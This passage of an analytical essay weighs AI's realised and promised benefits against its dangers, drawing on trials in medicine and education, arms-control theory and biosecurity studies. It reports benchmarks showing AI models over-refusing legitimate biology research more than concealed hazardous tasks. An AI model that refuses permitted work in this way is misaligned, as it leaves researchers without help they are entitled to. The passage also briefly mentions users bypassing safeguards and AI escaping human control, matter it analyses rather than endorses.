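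Evidence this good is unusual. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI support for clinicians, finds the strongest signs of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where software flags something in an image and a doctor decides what it is. But doctors may also lose skill when they use such software. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without the software, doctors found adenomas in about 28 percent of patients before it was introduced and 22 percent afterwards. Other changes at the centres may have contributed to the drop, but if the doctors had come to depend on the software, part of its benefit was making up for skill they had lost.

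Most of AI's expected benefit in drug discovery is yet to come. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target and design a drug, rentosertib, that acts on it. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the drug on 71 patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air on average, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 less. The result is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 patients and the trial was mainly designed to check safety. Larger trials will take years, even if AI speeds up the design of new drugs.

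At an earlier stage still, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory tests from November 2026. The company asked GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, to design small proteins that attach to five chosen targets, which is often the first step towards a medicine. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked the candidates. Of 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9 percent) attached to their targets, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reported in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). The original paper on RFdiffusion, a model made only for protein design, gave a rate of 19 percent, though the experiments were separate and the comparison is rough. It is remarkable that a general-purpose model can do this work at all, but the same ability worries specialists in biological weapons. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*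 found that an earlier OpenAI model excelled at protein design and at tests of knowledge relevant to misuse. A protein that attaches to its target in a laboratory is many steps from a treatment, and most candidates fail along the way.

### Education

Education trials usually report results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of 0.3 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the class to above about 62 percent of it. Good one-to-one human tutoring achieves roughly that gain, and often costs several thousand dollars per pupil per year.

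Several recent trials of AI report gains of about the same size. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, let teachers of statistics, data analysis and similar subjects build their own AI aids, such as practice tutors and simulated clients for students to interview. They randomly chose which classes would start at once and which would wait a term. The study covered 7,200 students, and the AI aids raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.32 standard deviations. The plausible range was wide, from 0.06 to 0.59, and part of the gain may have come from teachers rethinking their courses with technical help.

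*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, reports a trial of Google's chatbot in mathematics lessons in Sierra Leone. Teachers planned the lessons, and pupils worked in pairs with the chatbot for about half of them. The trial covered 1,763 pupils, and after roughly eight weeks the classes using the chatbot scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the others. Google was testing its own product, though an outside firm wrote and ran the exams. In a smaller British trial, human tutors checked every message from the AI before a pupil saw it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the education company Eedi, reports that 66.2 percent of these pupils could then solve a new kind of problem, compared with 60.7 percent of those tutored only by humans. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports an effect size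 of 0.33 in a trial of revision for GCSE science, the exams that English pupils take at about 16. But 31 percent of the pupils never took the final test, and more of them dropped out of the group without AI, which could have distorted the result in either direction.

The results are weaker when schools simply make a tutor available for a long time. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Pupils who were behind in mathematics practised on the Khan Academy website with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that gives hints and withholds answers. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as other research predicts for the same website without AI. Nearly all of them tried the tutor, but the typical pupil used it in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and most messages were one- or two-word answers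 or clicks on suggested prompts. The programme was good value at about $15 per pupil per year, though probably because of the practice rather than the AI.

AI can also make students learn less. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports an experiment that gave almost a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher during practice than students without one. But the chatbot had done some of the thinking that practice is meant to train, and once the researchers took it away, those students scored 17 percent lower than the ones who had never had it. A second version, with instructions to protect learning, raised practice scores by 127 percent and largely avoided the later loss.

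Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, seem to contradict this. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and allowed a random half to use ordinary ChatGPT. Those students scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the control group on a test straight afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, both times without AI. The logs show that most students who used AI asked it to explain things and only 9 percent mainly had it write for them, which may be why the results differ from those in Turkey. That small group's essays were no better than the control group's a week later. The time limit also removed the temptation in homework to let AI finish the job and stop early. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes growing evidence, including a June 2026 working paper called "Faster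 Completion, Less Learning", that many pupils do this.

AI tutoring can produce real gains when teachers build lessons around it, but that doesn't mean it will produce them wherever pupils use it.

### Productivity and jobs

Workers in many occupations do particular tasks faster or better with AI. Contractor and Reyes list studies that found gains in writing, software, consulting, customer support, legal work, sales and taxi driving. In one of the largest, Cui and colleagues (2026) combined three experiments on nearly 5,000 software developers and found that those with an AI coding assistant completed about 26 percent more tasks. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents, found that AI suggestions helped them solve 15 percent more problems per hour. New and less skilled agents gained the most. The best agents became a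 little faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

The assistants in those studies were much weaker than today's, so the figures probably understate what AI can now do for a single task. They may still overstate its effect on a whole company, where somebody has to check the extra work and find a customer for it. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) compared surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with official records. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3 percent of their time, but the records showed no detectable change in their pay or hours. The study ended in 2024, before AI agents could take over long tasks, so the lack of a detectable change is weak evidence about 2026.

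The clearest sign of job losses is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by more than a tenth relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen. Higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology could explain some of this, though the pattern persisted when the study compared workers within the same companies.

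It is also unclear whether workers who produce more with AI become better at their jobs. Contractor and Reyes describe mixed results from studies that later tested people without AI. Senior patent lawyers improved after working with an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. Software developers who learned an unfamiliar programming tool with AI did substantially worse on a later test than those who learned without it. Adults with little education kept some of the gains they had made with AI. AI may therefore raise novices' short-term output more than that of experienced workers, but do less to build the skills novices will need later.

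Some of the largest gains may go to ordinary users and never appear in wages or output. In 2025, Collis and Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98, and from this they estimated a benefit of about $97 billion a year in the United States. People are bad at answering such questions precisely, but a free service can clearly be worth far more to its users than they pay for it.

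### What more capable models would add

If governments stopped companies from building more capable models tomorrow, none of these benefits would disappear. Hospitals could go on using the mammography software, and hospitals that do not have it yet could buy it. A limit on further development would forfeit only the extra benefits of the systems it prevented or delayed. Someone who cites the Swedish trial against a pause is therefore counting benefits that a pause would leave mostly intact. The trial is a better argument against rules on use, since a law that kept AI out of clinics would forfeit benefits that already exist.

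*N* − *E* varies by field. In breast screening, it may be close to zero for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish trial's software, Transpara, as a convolutional neural network, a type of program specialised in recognising images. The trial enrolled its last women in December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release. Engineers could keep improving such software under a ban on superintelligence.

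Education also seems to need better use of AI more than it needs more capable AI. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference between studies that used ChatGPT 3.5 and those that used ChatGPT 4. Both versions are long out of date, so the finding cannot show that later progress is worthless. But the Tennessee pupils ignored Khanmigo for reasons other than its ability at mathematics. Khan Academy's leaders have called it "a non-event" for most students, and the organisation has redesigned it to start automatically during practice. In Sierra Leone, pupils who were already strong in mathematics gained the most, and Google's researchers wrote that helping weaker pupils "will not come for free from improving AI capabilities".

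In scientific research, by contrast, a ban could give up important benefits. On MotifBench, a computer test of designing proteins around a given structure, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. A newer model that OpenAI had not released met the test's requirements with 43.7 percent of its designs, against 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion. Laboratory work has not yet confirmed that lead, but the improvement came from a more capable general model, and a pause would prevent the development of such models. Amodei's compressed century of medical progress falls almost entirely within *N* − *E*.

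Existing and future benefits are not entirely separate. Companies run today's models on the same chips they use to train new ones, so a government that enforced a pause by restricting chips could make existing services scarcer. Investors also subsidize some of today's cheap access because they expect much more profitable systems later, and prices might rise if they stopped expecting them. Development makes models cheaper and more reliable as well as more powerful, so a pause that still allowed improvements in cost and reliability would sacrifice fewer benefits than one that stopped all development.

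Once the realised benefits are set aside, the case against limiting development rests mainly on promised benefits, which may well be worth more than everything AI has done so far. But nobody has observed the benefits of superintelligence, just as nobody has observed a catastrophe that it caused. Dismissing the danger because it has not happened yet would mean dismissing the promised cures too. If AI's continued improvement is a reason to take the cures seriously, the same improvement might also make the danger real.

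### What nuclear technology has given

Step 2 compares AI only with nuclear weapons, but nuclear technology as a whole has large benefits too. Reactors produce about 9 percent of the world's electricity and about two thirds of France's, with very little carbon dioxide and less of the air pollution that makes coal deadly. Research reactors supply the raw material for technetium-99m, a radioactive substance that doctors inject to scan the heart or bones. Hospitals use it in tens of millions of scans a year.

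Nuclear history also shows that a technology's benefits can fall far short of what was promised. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that the next generation would have electricity too cheap to meter. That did not happen, and nuclear power stations have often cost far more than their builders expected. Governments also tried using nuclear explosions for civilian purposes. In the 1960s and early 1970s the United States set off 27 of them under Project Plowshare, which aimed to dig harbours and release natural gas. Soviet engineers carried out more than 100, including one in 1966 that put out a gas-well fire that had burned for almost three years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty even promised countries without nuclear weapons a share in the benefits of peaceful explosions. Those benefits turned out to be small, and radioactive contamination spoiled many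 of the projects.

### Deterrence

People who defend nuclear weapons claim a much greater benefit for them, which is deterrence, or preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable damage in return. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that these weapons make leaders cautious because even a reckless one can see that a nuclear war would bring ruin. The great powers fought two world wars in the first half of the twentieth century and have not fought another since. If the bomb prevented even one war on the scale of the Second World War, it saved tens of millions of lives, and no use of AI so far has done anything comparable. The United States also threatens to retaliate for attacks on allies such as Japan and Germany, which may be one reason they have not built their own bombs.

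Critics question how much nuclear weapons have done to keep the peace. John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the memory of the Second World War and the superpowers' satisfaction with the status quo would have kept the peace anyway. Nuclear weapons did not stop Egypt and Syria from attacking Israel in 1973 or Argentina from seizing the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. India and Pakistan fought around Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear bombs. Deterrence can also fail by accident. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistakenly indicated that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, chose to treat the warning as a false alarm. Much of what a nuclear arsenal provides is protection from other countries' arsenals, which nobody would need if no country had nuclear weapons.

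Waltz's case is strong enough that we cannot simply assume in step 2 that nuclear weapons are useless. But any benefit they provide comes from their power to destroy, so a government could not remove the danger and keep the deterrent. AI that reads mammograms does not depend on a threat to be useful.

AI's benefits are also easier for people to see than those of nuclear technology. ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million weekly users, according to figures that Contractor and Reyes cite, and each of them can see what it did for them. A household cannot tell nuclear electricity from any other kind, and nobody can point to a war that deterrence prevented. The contrast is sharpest for chatbots. A Swedish woman whose cancer AI software helped to find may owe it her life, but she would notice its help far less than a student notices a chatbot's help with an essay, even if the student learned nothing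 from it.

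## Whether the benefits can be separated from the dangers

Large benefits count against a limit on AI only if the limit would take some of them away. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. This took nothing away from people who use AI in medicine, education or programming, so AI's usefulness in those fields was no argument against the agreement. But if the only way to stop AI from helping a terrorist were to shut down every chatbot, the limit would take away everything that people gain from chatbots. When benefits are this hard to separate from dangers, their loss is a real argument against a limit, though governments might still have good reason to impose one.

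### Why some dual-use technologies are harder to limit than others

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, yet governments have agreed to limit only some weapons. In *Dual Use Deception* (*International Organization*), Vaynman and Volpe (2023) try to explain why. They compared, on two scales, 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, from early firearms to cyber weapons.

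The first scale is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on whether the two differ in appearance, development and deployment, and on how long it takes to convert one into the other. A battleship scores high because it has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship carries. The second scale is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Nuclear technology scores low because it has only a few important, expensive uses, mostly at isolated sites.

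Both scales matter because a government will rarely accept a limit unless it can check that its rivals are complying. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely. If the technology is also used everywhere, a close look reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement, such as how a rival's army communicates or how its factories work. Governments can usually cope with either problem alone. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships without inspectors, because intelligence services could recognise a battleship while it was still in the shipyard. Nuclear agreements need inspectors, but inspecting a uranium plant reveals little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

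When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is deeply integrated into the armed forces and the economy, governments need inspections that they cannot safely allow. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone". The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit weapons that attack satellites. A ban would have required close inspection, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with it to sabotage it. But by then both armed forces relied on satellites for navigation, intelligence and much else, and the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much.

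The table gives Vaynman and Volpe's scores for five technologies. They did not score AI because they included only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, but they predict in their conclusion where AI will fall.

| Technology | Easy to tell military from civilian uses? | Widely used in the armed forces? | Widely used in the civilian economy? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks and other armoured vehicles | Yes | Yes | No | Agreements with limited inspections or none |
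| Nuclear technology | No | No | No | Agreement with intrusive inspections |
| Chemical technology | No | No | Yes | Agreement with intrusive inspections |
| Biological technology since 1953 | No | No | Yes | Agreement without inspections |
| Cyber weapons | No | Yes | Yes | No agreement |
| AI (forecast) | No | Yes | Yes | No agreement expected |

They expect the difference between military and civilian AI to lie deep in the software, so an inspector would need access to its inner workings to find it. Governments would refuse that access because the same software would run in many other places.

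The two scales describe real obstacles, but they do not settle the outcome. Chemical and biological technology have identical scores in the table, so something else must explain why chemical weapons are subject to one of the strictest inspection systems in the world while the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The dead zone also contains only five cases, and one of them is motor vehicles, which governments have had little reason to ban.

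A technology's military and civilian uses can also become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles, largely because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the Soviet military had moved its missiles into underground silos, and space rockets had become larger. American analysts could tell the two apart in satellite pictures, and the two governments agreed on limits without inspections. Nobody had designed the rockets to make arms control easier, but AI companies could deliberately make dangerous systems easier to recognise, for example by keeping specialised biological abilities out of general chatbots.

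The account also applies better to treaties than to national laws. Inspections of widely used technology are risky because the inspectors may work for a rival. A government that audits its own AI companies, as Illinois now requires, faces far less of that risk. Even if Vaynman and Volpe are right that a treaty on military AI is out of reach, governments could still limit AI at home.

For technologies in the dead zone, they suggest limiting behaviour rather than capabilities, as Biden and Xi did with nuclear launches. They acknowledge that other countries can then respond to a violation only after the damage is done. A late response may be tolerable for theft of trade secrets, but it would be useless against an irreversible loss of control.

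### Counting material, as nuclear inspectors do

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks civil nuclear programmes mainly by accounting for nuclear material. A government declares how much it has and where. Inspectors measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare the records with what they find. If material is missing, the agency can report the country to the United Nations Security Council.

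The same nuclear plant can serve peaceful or military purposes. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can, with more work, enrich it for bombs. France extracts plutonium from spent fuel to make new fuel for its reactors, so Klyman and Piliero go too far when they say that extracting plutonium has no peaceful purpose. Vaynman and Volpe score the peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology as hard to distinguish, and they are right about enrichment and plutonium plants. The "hard lines between peaceful and military use" that Klyman and Piliero describe fit a reactor that runs on imported fuel much better.

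Nuclear accounting can fail. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq pursued a bomb partly at undeclared sites while inspectors visited its declared ones. The agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared work. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. At best, the system gives other governments warning, and they must then decide what to do.

Several works that Hatz reviews propose tracking advanced chips in the same way. Inspectors would need to know both where the chips were and what they were computing, because the same data centre can train a dangerous model one month and run a hospital's software the next. Enrichment plants pose the same problem, but uranium enriched for a bomb is measurably different from uranium enriched for a reactor, and nobody has an equally simple test for a computation.

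Governments would also need to set a threshold of computation above which training requires permission. Physics fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs, but better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a given ability requires. If the requirement halved every year, after five years a developer could match a once-restricted system with one thirty-second of the computation. To stop this, governments would have to keep lowering the threshold. Each reduction would restrict more harmless projects, so a limit that at first blocked few of AI's benefits could eventually block many.

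Accounting also works for plutonium because nobody can copy it, so any stolen material is missing from the inventory. Someone who steals an AI model by copying it leaves the original in place, and an inventory would not reveal the theft. Counting chips could therefore help control who trains the most advanced models and who runs them on a large scale, but not where a finished model goes. AI Frontiers adds that openly released models may be good enough for most military and criminal purposes even if they are somewhat behind the best. In that case, states and criminals would have little need for restricted chips. This is a serious objection to using chip controls against everyday misuse, but it matters less if the aim is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which would presumably come first from the companies with the most chips.

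### Banning purposes, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does

Chemists faced a similar problem of separating benefits from dangers long before AI. Phosgene killed many thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it in large quantities to make plastics. A treaty that banned every chemical capable of killing people would have closed much of the chemical industry.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons by their intended use rather than by a list of substances. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack, so the ban also covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet. Chlorine is not on the treaty's lists of closely monitored chemicals, and anyone may use it to purify water, but a government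 that drops it on a town violates the treaty.

Inspectors can't observe a purpose directly, so the treaty also requires the types and quantities of chemicals to fit the purpose that the owner claims, which they can check. A few grams of a nerve agent may be reasonable for a laboratory that tests protective equipment, but several tonnes would not be. Members declare relevant factories, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit them. Vaynman and Volpe note that chemical companies pressed for limits on these inspections to protect their trade secrets. By 2023 the members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But the inspections did not catch or deter everyone. Syria used sarin in 2017, four years after it joined.

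AI companies already apply a purpose test when they forbid customers to use a model for weapons or fraud. To work as the chemical weapons treaty does, the test would need a counterpart to the types and quantities of chemicals, such as a pattern of requests that makes little sense for the work a customer claims to do. Someone would also have to be able to see those requests. A company can see them when it runs the model on its own computers, but nobody can monitor a person who runs a downloaded open model at home.

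Even a company with full records can find it hard to judge what its users intend. In September 2026 Anthropic published a study of possible biological misuse of its models. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that the company found about 35 research efforts of concern in 30 days. In the five cases it described, the users were working scientists who had bypassed its regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic blocked accounts, but it could not be certain whether the users meant harm or were doing legitimate science.

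A purpose test also assumes that someone has a harmful purpose. No human ordered the attack on Hugging Face, and a treaty modeled on the chemical weapons treaty would have permitted OpenAI's test as research. Purpose tests are suited to preventing misuse of AI but do little to prevent people from losing control of it.

### Medicines and poisons

Biology and drug design show how closely benefits and dangers can be connected. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and three colleagues published *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. Their company's software proposed new molecules and predicted their toxicity so that chemists could avoid the harmful ones. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats, they had the software look for toxic molecules instead. It proposed about 40,000 in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX and many compounds that appeared to be new.

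Nobody made or tested the new molecules, so the experiment did not show that they would work as weapons. It did show that predictions of toxicity are useful for making both medicines and poisons. A company could not remove the dangerous knowledge from such software without losing the useful knowledge, because they are the same. But anyone who wants to use a list of molecules must still obtain ingredients and make a compound. Governments regulate both steps, so they can sometimes block dangerous uses and allow beneficial ones even when engineers cannot separate the two inside the software.

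The later stages also limit how much AI helps an attacker. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that used a harmless virus and together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, without the filters companies use to block dangerous requests, while the other half had only the internet.

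Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three central tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. At growing cells, 69 percent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without it, though chance could explain the difference. Those with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

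The trial is good evidence that access to a mid-2025 chatbot did not give most novices the skills of a virologist, but weaker evidence that AI made no difference. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group to finish, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The models tested are now well over a year old, and trained biologists with bad intentions might gain more from AI than novices do.

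Hong and colleagues found the clearest sign of help from AI in growing cells, a basic skill in cancer research and vaccine development. If AI teaches novices laboratory skills, it will help many more future medical researchers than terrorists, and no filter could limit that help to the researchers. Filters are more likely to work on the much smaller body of knowledge that is useful mainly for causing mass harm.

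In *BioTIER* (2026), Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues at SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, propose dividing biology into three groups of topics. Companies would keep a very small set of the most dangerous topics out of training data and refuse questions about them from general users. Verified scientists could ask about a second set, which has notable potential for misuse but also legitimate uses in research. Everything else would be open to everyone. They argue that only a tiny fraction of tens of millions of biomedical papers describes methods that could lead to a catastrophe. If they are right, limits aimed at those methods would hinder medicine very little.

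### How often safeguards block legitimate research

Existing safeguards distinguish poorly between ordinary and hazardous research. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents, each a combination of a model and the software that runs it, on 61 ordinary research tasks adapted from published papers and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard. The agents refused between 7 and 74 percent of the ordinary tasks and between 1 and 62 percent of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused ordinary tasks more often than hazardous ones.

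Most refusals came from automatic filters, which block a request before the model processes it. The filter on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, blocked 40 percent of the ordinary tasks, and the model itself refused only another 4 percent. The filters appear to react to alarming words, which are common in published papers about diseases and which the invented tasks were written to avoid. Wintermute and colleagues stress that the ordinary tasks were not perfectly safe, so a cautious company might reasonably refuse some of them. Their figures measure refusals in a demanding test, not the share of all biologists' questions that companies block.

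In *RefusalBench* (2026), Weidener, Brkić and colleagues report a more encouraging result. They wrote research requests in sets of three, which asked for the same kind of work on a harmless human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, and one from a toxin or an organism under the strictest controls. The 19 models they tested refused anywhere from almost none to about 95 percent of the requests. But the overall refusal rate is a poor measure of how well a model distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones. A better measure is the refusal rate for the riskiest requests minus the rate for harmless ones, which is zero for a model that refuses everything or answers everything.

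Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, did best on this measure, with a gap of 79 percentage points. It also refused everything in a separate set of plainly harmful requests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had a gap 65 percent smaller than earlier versions and was no better at spotting the riskiest requests, so its extra caution hindered researchers without improving safety in any way that the test could detect. However, even the riskiest requests described legitimate research, so refusing them was not always correct.

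The results of these two tests are consistent, because Weidener and colleagues named the protein and the organism openly in their requests, whereas Wintermute and colleagues hid the hazard in the data. AI companies can already separate dangerous from harmless work fairly well when users are honest about what they are doing, but they do much worse when users conceal it, as someone planning an attack would.

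A filter for a rare danger will block many innocent people even if it is accurate. If a million people ask a model about biology and ten of them want to cause harm, a filter that stops nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 5 percent of everyone else will block about 50,000 legitimate users. That might be justified if one of the nine could start a pandemic, but it explains why researchers complain. Giving verified scientists wider access would wrongly block fewer of them, but it would not remove the danger, since the users in Anthropic's cases were working scientists who might well have passed a credential check.

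How much a refusal hinders a researcher depends on the alternatives. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a researcher asking several models about a laboratory method for analysing patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, but all the openly available models answered, and a colleague with expertise in the method rated the best of them above an earlier Claude model. One question can't establish how often this happens, but it does show that when one company blocks a request, honest and dishonest researchers alike can turn to another model, so the benefit remains and so does some of the danger.

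### Narrow tools and general systems

Another approach separates AI by type of system instead of by use. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the Superintelligence Statement, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports building it. Hinton signed the statement, which is consistent with his view that stopping AI would be a mistake, because the ban would not cover useful AI tools.

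In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who leads the institute, argues that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, wide generality and the autonomy to act without supervision. He thinks a system with only one or two of these would remain a tool. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does that one task extremely well and can do nothing else. Two of its developers received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, and it has not raised fears of an AI takeover. Aguirre would limit the computation that companies may use to train and run a system, because regulators can measure computation more easily than intelligence.

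Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) argues that the largest benefits depend on the combination that Aguirre wants to avoid. He expects AI to compress a century of medicine into a decade by choosing questions, inventing methods and directing experiments as a scientist would, not merely by analysing data for human scientists. AlphaFold made one step of biological research much faster, but many other steps still depend on people.

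Some early evidence supports this. Weidener and colleagues describe a laboratory in which GPT-5, a general-purpose model, directed six rounds of experiments and tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. The model cut the cost of making proteins this way by 40 percent, while people only prepared and handled the materials. General models now also operate the specialised programs that biologists use to design proteins. This makes Aguirre's line harder to draw, since a collection of narrow tools can become part of a general system once an agent can use all of them.

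Narrow tools can also be dangerous. The software in Urbina's experiment was a specialised drug-design program that could not deceive anyone or pursue its own plans, so a ban on superintelligence would not have covered it. Separating AI by type of system could reduce the risk of losing control, but governments would still need safeguards against people who misuse narrow tools.

Amodei is probably right that a world with only narrow tools would miss some of the largest benefits. But the Superintelligence Statement would leave today's general models in use and let companies improve them short of superintelligence. Nobody knows how much of Amodei's compressed century could be achieved within that limit. He describes millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, which many people would already call superintelligence. Opponents of the ban could strengthen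 their case by naming important benefits that only superintelligence could provide, and supporters could strengthen theirs by specifying exactly which systems they would forbid.

### Is AI "completely inseparable"?

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper, describes AI research as "completely inseparable between civilian and military applications", since both use the same models, training methods and hardware. Dasdan calls it structurally impossible to restrict military AI while permitting civilian AI. This is one of the paper's reasons for arguing that competition will defeat attempts to restrain AI, as it has defeated hopes for a shorter working week. Dasdan considers nuclear and chemical technology partly separable, and argues that this made them easier to control.

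The comparison with older weapons does not strongly support the claim that AI is harder to control because its civilian and military uses are hard to distinguish. Vaynman and Volpe give nuclear and chemical technology the same score for this difficulty that they expect for AI, yet governments reached agreements on both because they accepted intrusive inspections. If AI is harder to control, the better explanation is that it is used so widely that inspections would expose too much.

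"Completely" is also wrong as a description of AI as a whole. The software that reads mammograms in Sweden cannot plan an air strike or answer questions about viruses. A government can forbid its army to put AI in charge of firing weapons without affecting hospitals, although a rival may find the ban hard to verify. Dasdan's analysis concerns systems that approach or exceed human-level intelligence. The claim is more plausible for these, because one model could do nearly any kind of mental work. But whether a use is military or civilian is then a poor guide to its danger, since a civilian company could lose control of such a system, and an army might use a less capable one only to schedule repairs.

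AI's benefits are hardest to separate from its dangers when a developer openly releases a capable general model, because the developer then gives up control over who uses it and how. While the model stays on the developer's computers, the developer can refuse some requests, give verified researchers more access and withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. How separable the benefits and dangers are therefore depends partly on how companies choose to release each model, and governments could regulate that choice.

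## How perceived benefits lower perceived risk

Step 3 of the argument is that AI seems less catastrophic than nuclear weapons, partly because it is so useful. Psychologists have found that people often judge useful things to be safer, and have argued for decades about why. Usefulness doesn't seem like a reason to think something is less dangerous, since a car is no less likely to crash because its owner needs it to get to work. The research is about perceived risk and perceived benefit, which are how risky and how useful people judge a technology to be, whatever the true figures.

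### Accepting a danger or failing to see it

The American engineer Chauncey Starr wanted to know how safe new technologies such as nuclear power stations had to be. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he compared the death rates of activities such as driving, flying and hunting with estimates of their monetary value to people. He concluded that the risk people accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so they accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. They also seemed to accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, than from things they could hardly avoid, such as the public electricity supply.

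If Starr was right, people trade safety for benefits. That would not support step 3, because someone can see a danger clearly and still accept it. Instead, it would connect the benefits in step 2 directly to the weaker limits in step 4, as in Hinton's version of the argument. Starr's method also had a serious weakness. Death rates show what people have put up with, but many of them may not have known the risk or had any say in it.

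In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues directly surveyed 76 people, who were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic group, and some of their husbands. One group rated the benefits to society of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, and another rated the risk of dying from them. The two sets of ratings showed little systematic relation. Participants thought many of the risks were too high, which counts against Starr's assumption that society had already settled on acceptable levels. They were willing to accept somewhat more risk from more beneficial activities, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

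Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. The riskiest and safest items were mostly the same as in 1978, and perceived risk was again unrelated to perceived benefit. Vaccinations scored 70 for benefit and 20 for risk, nuclear power 58 and 64, and smoking 13 and 56. This time people did not allow more risk for more beneficial activities.

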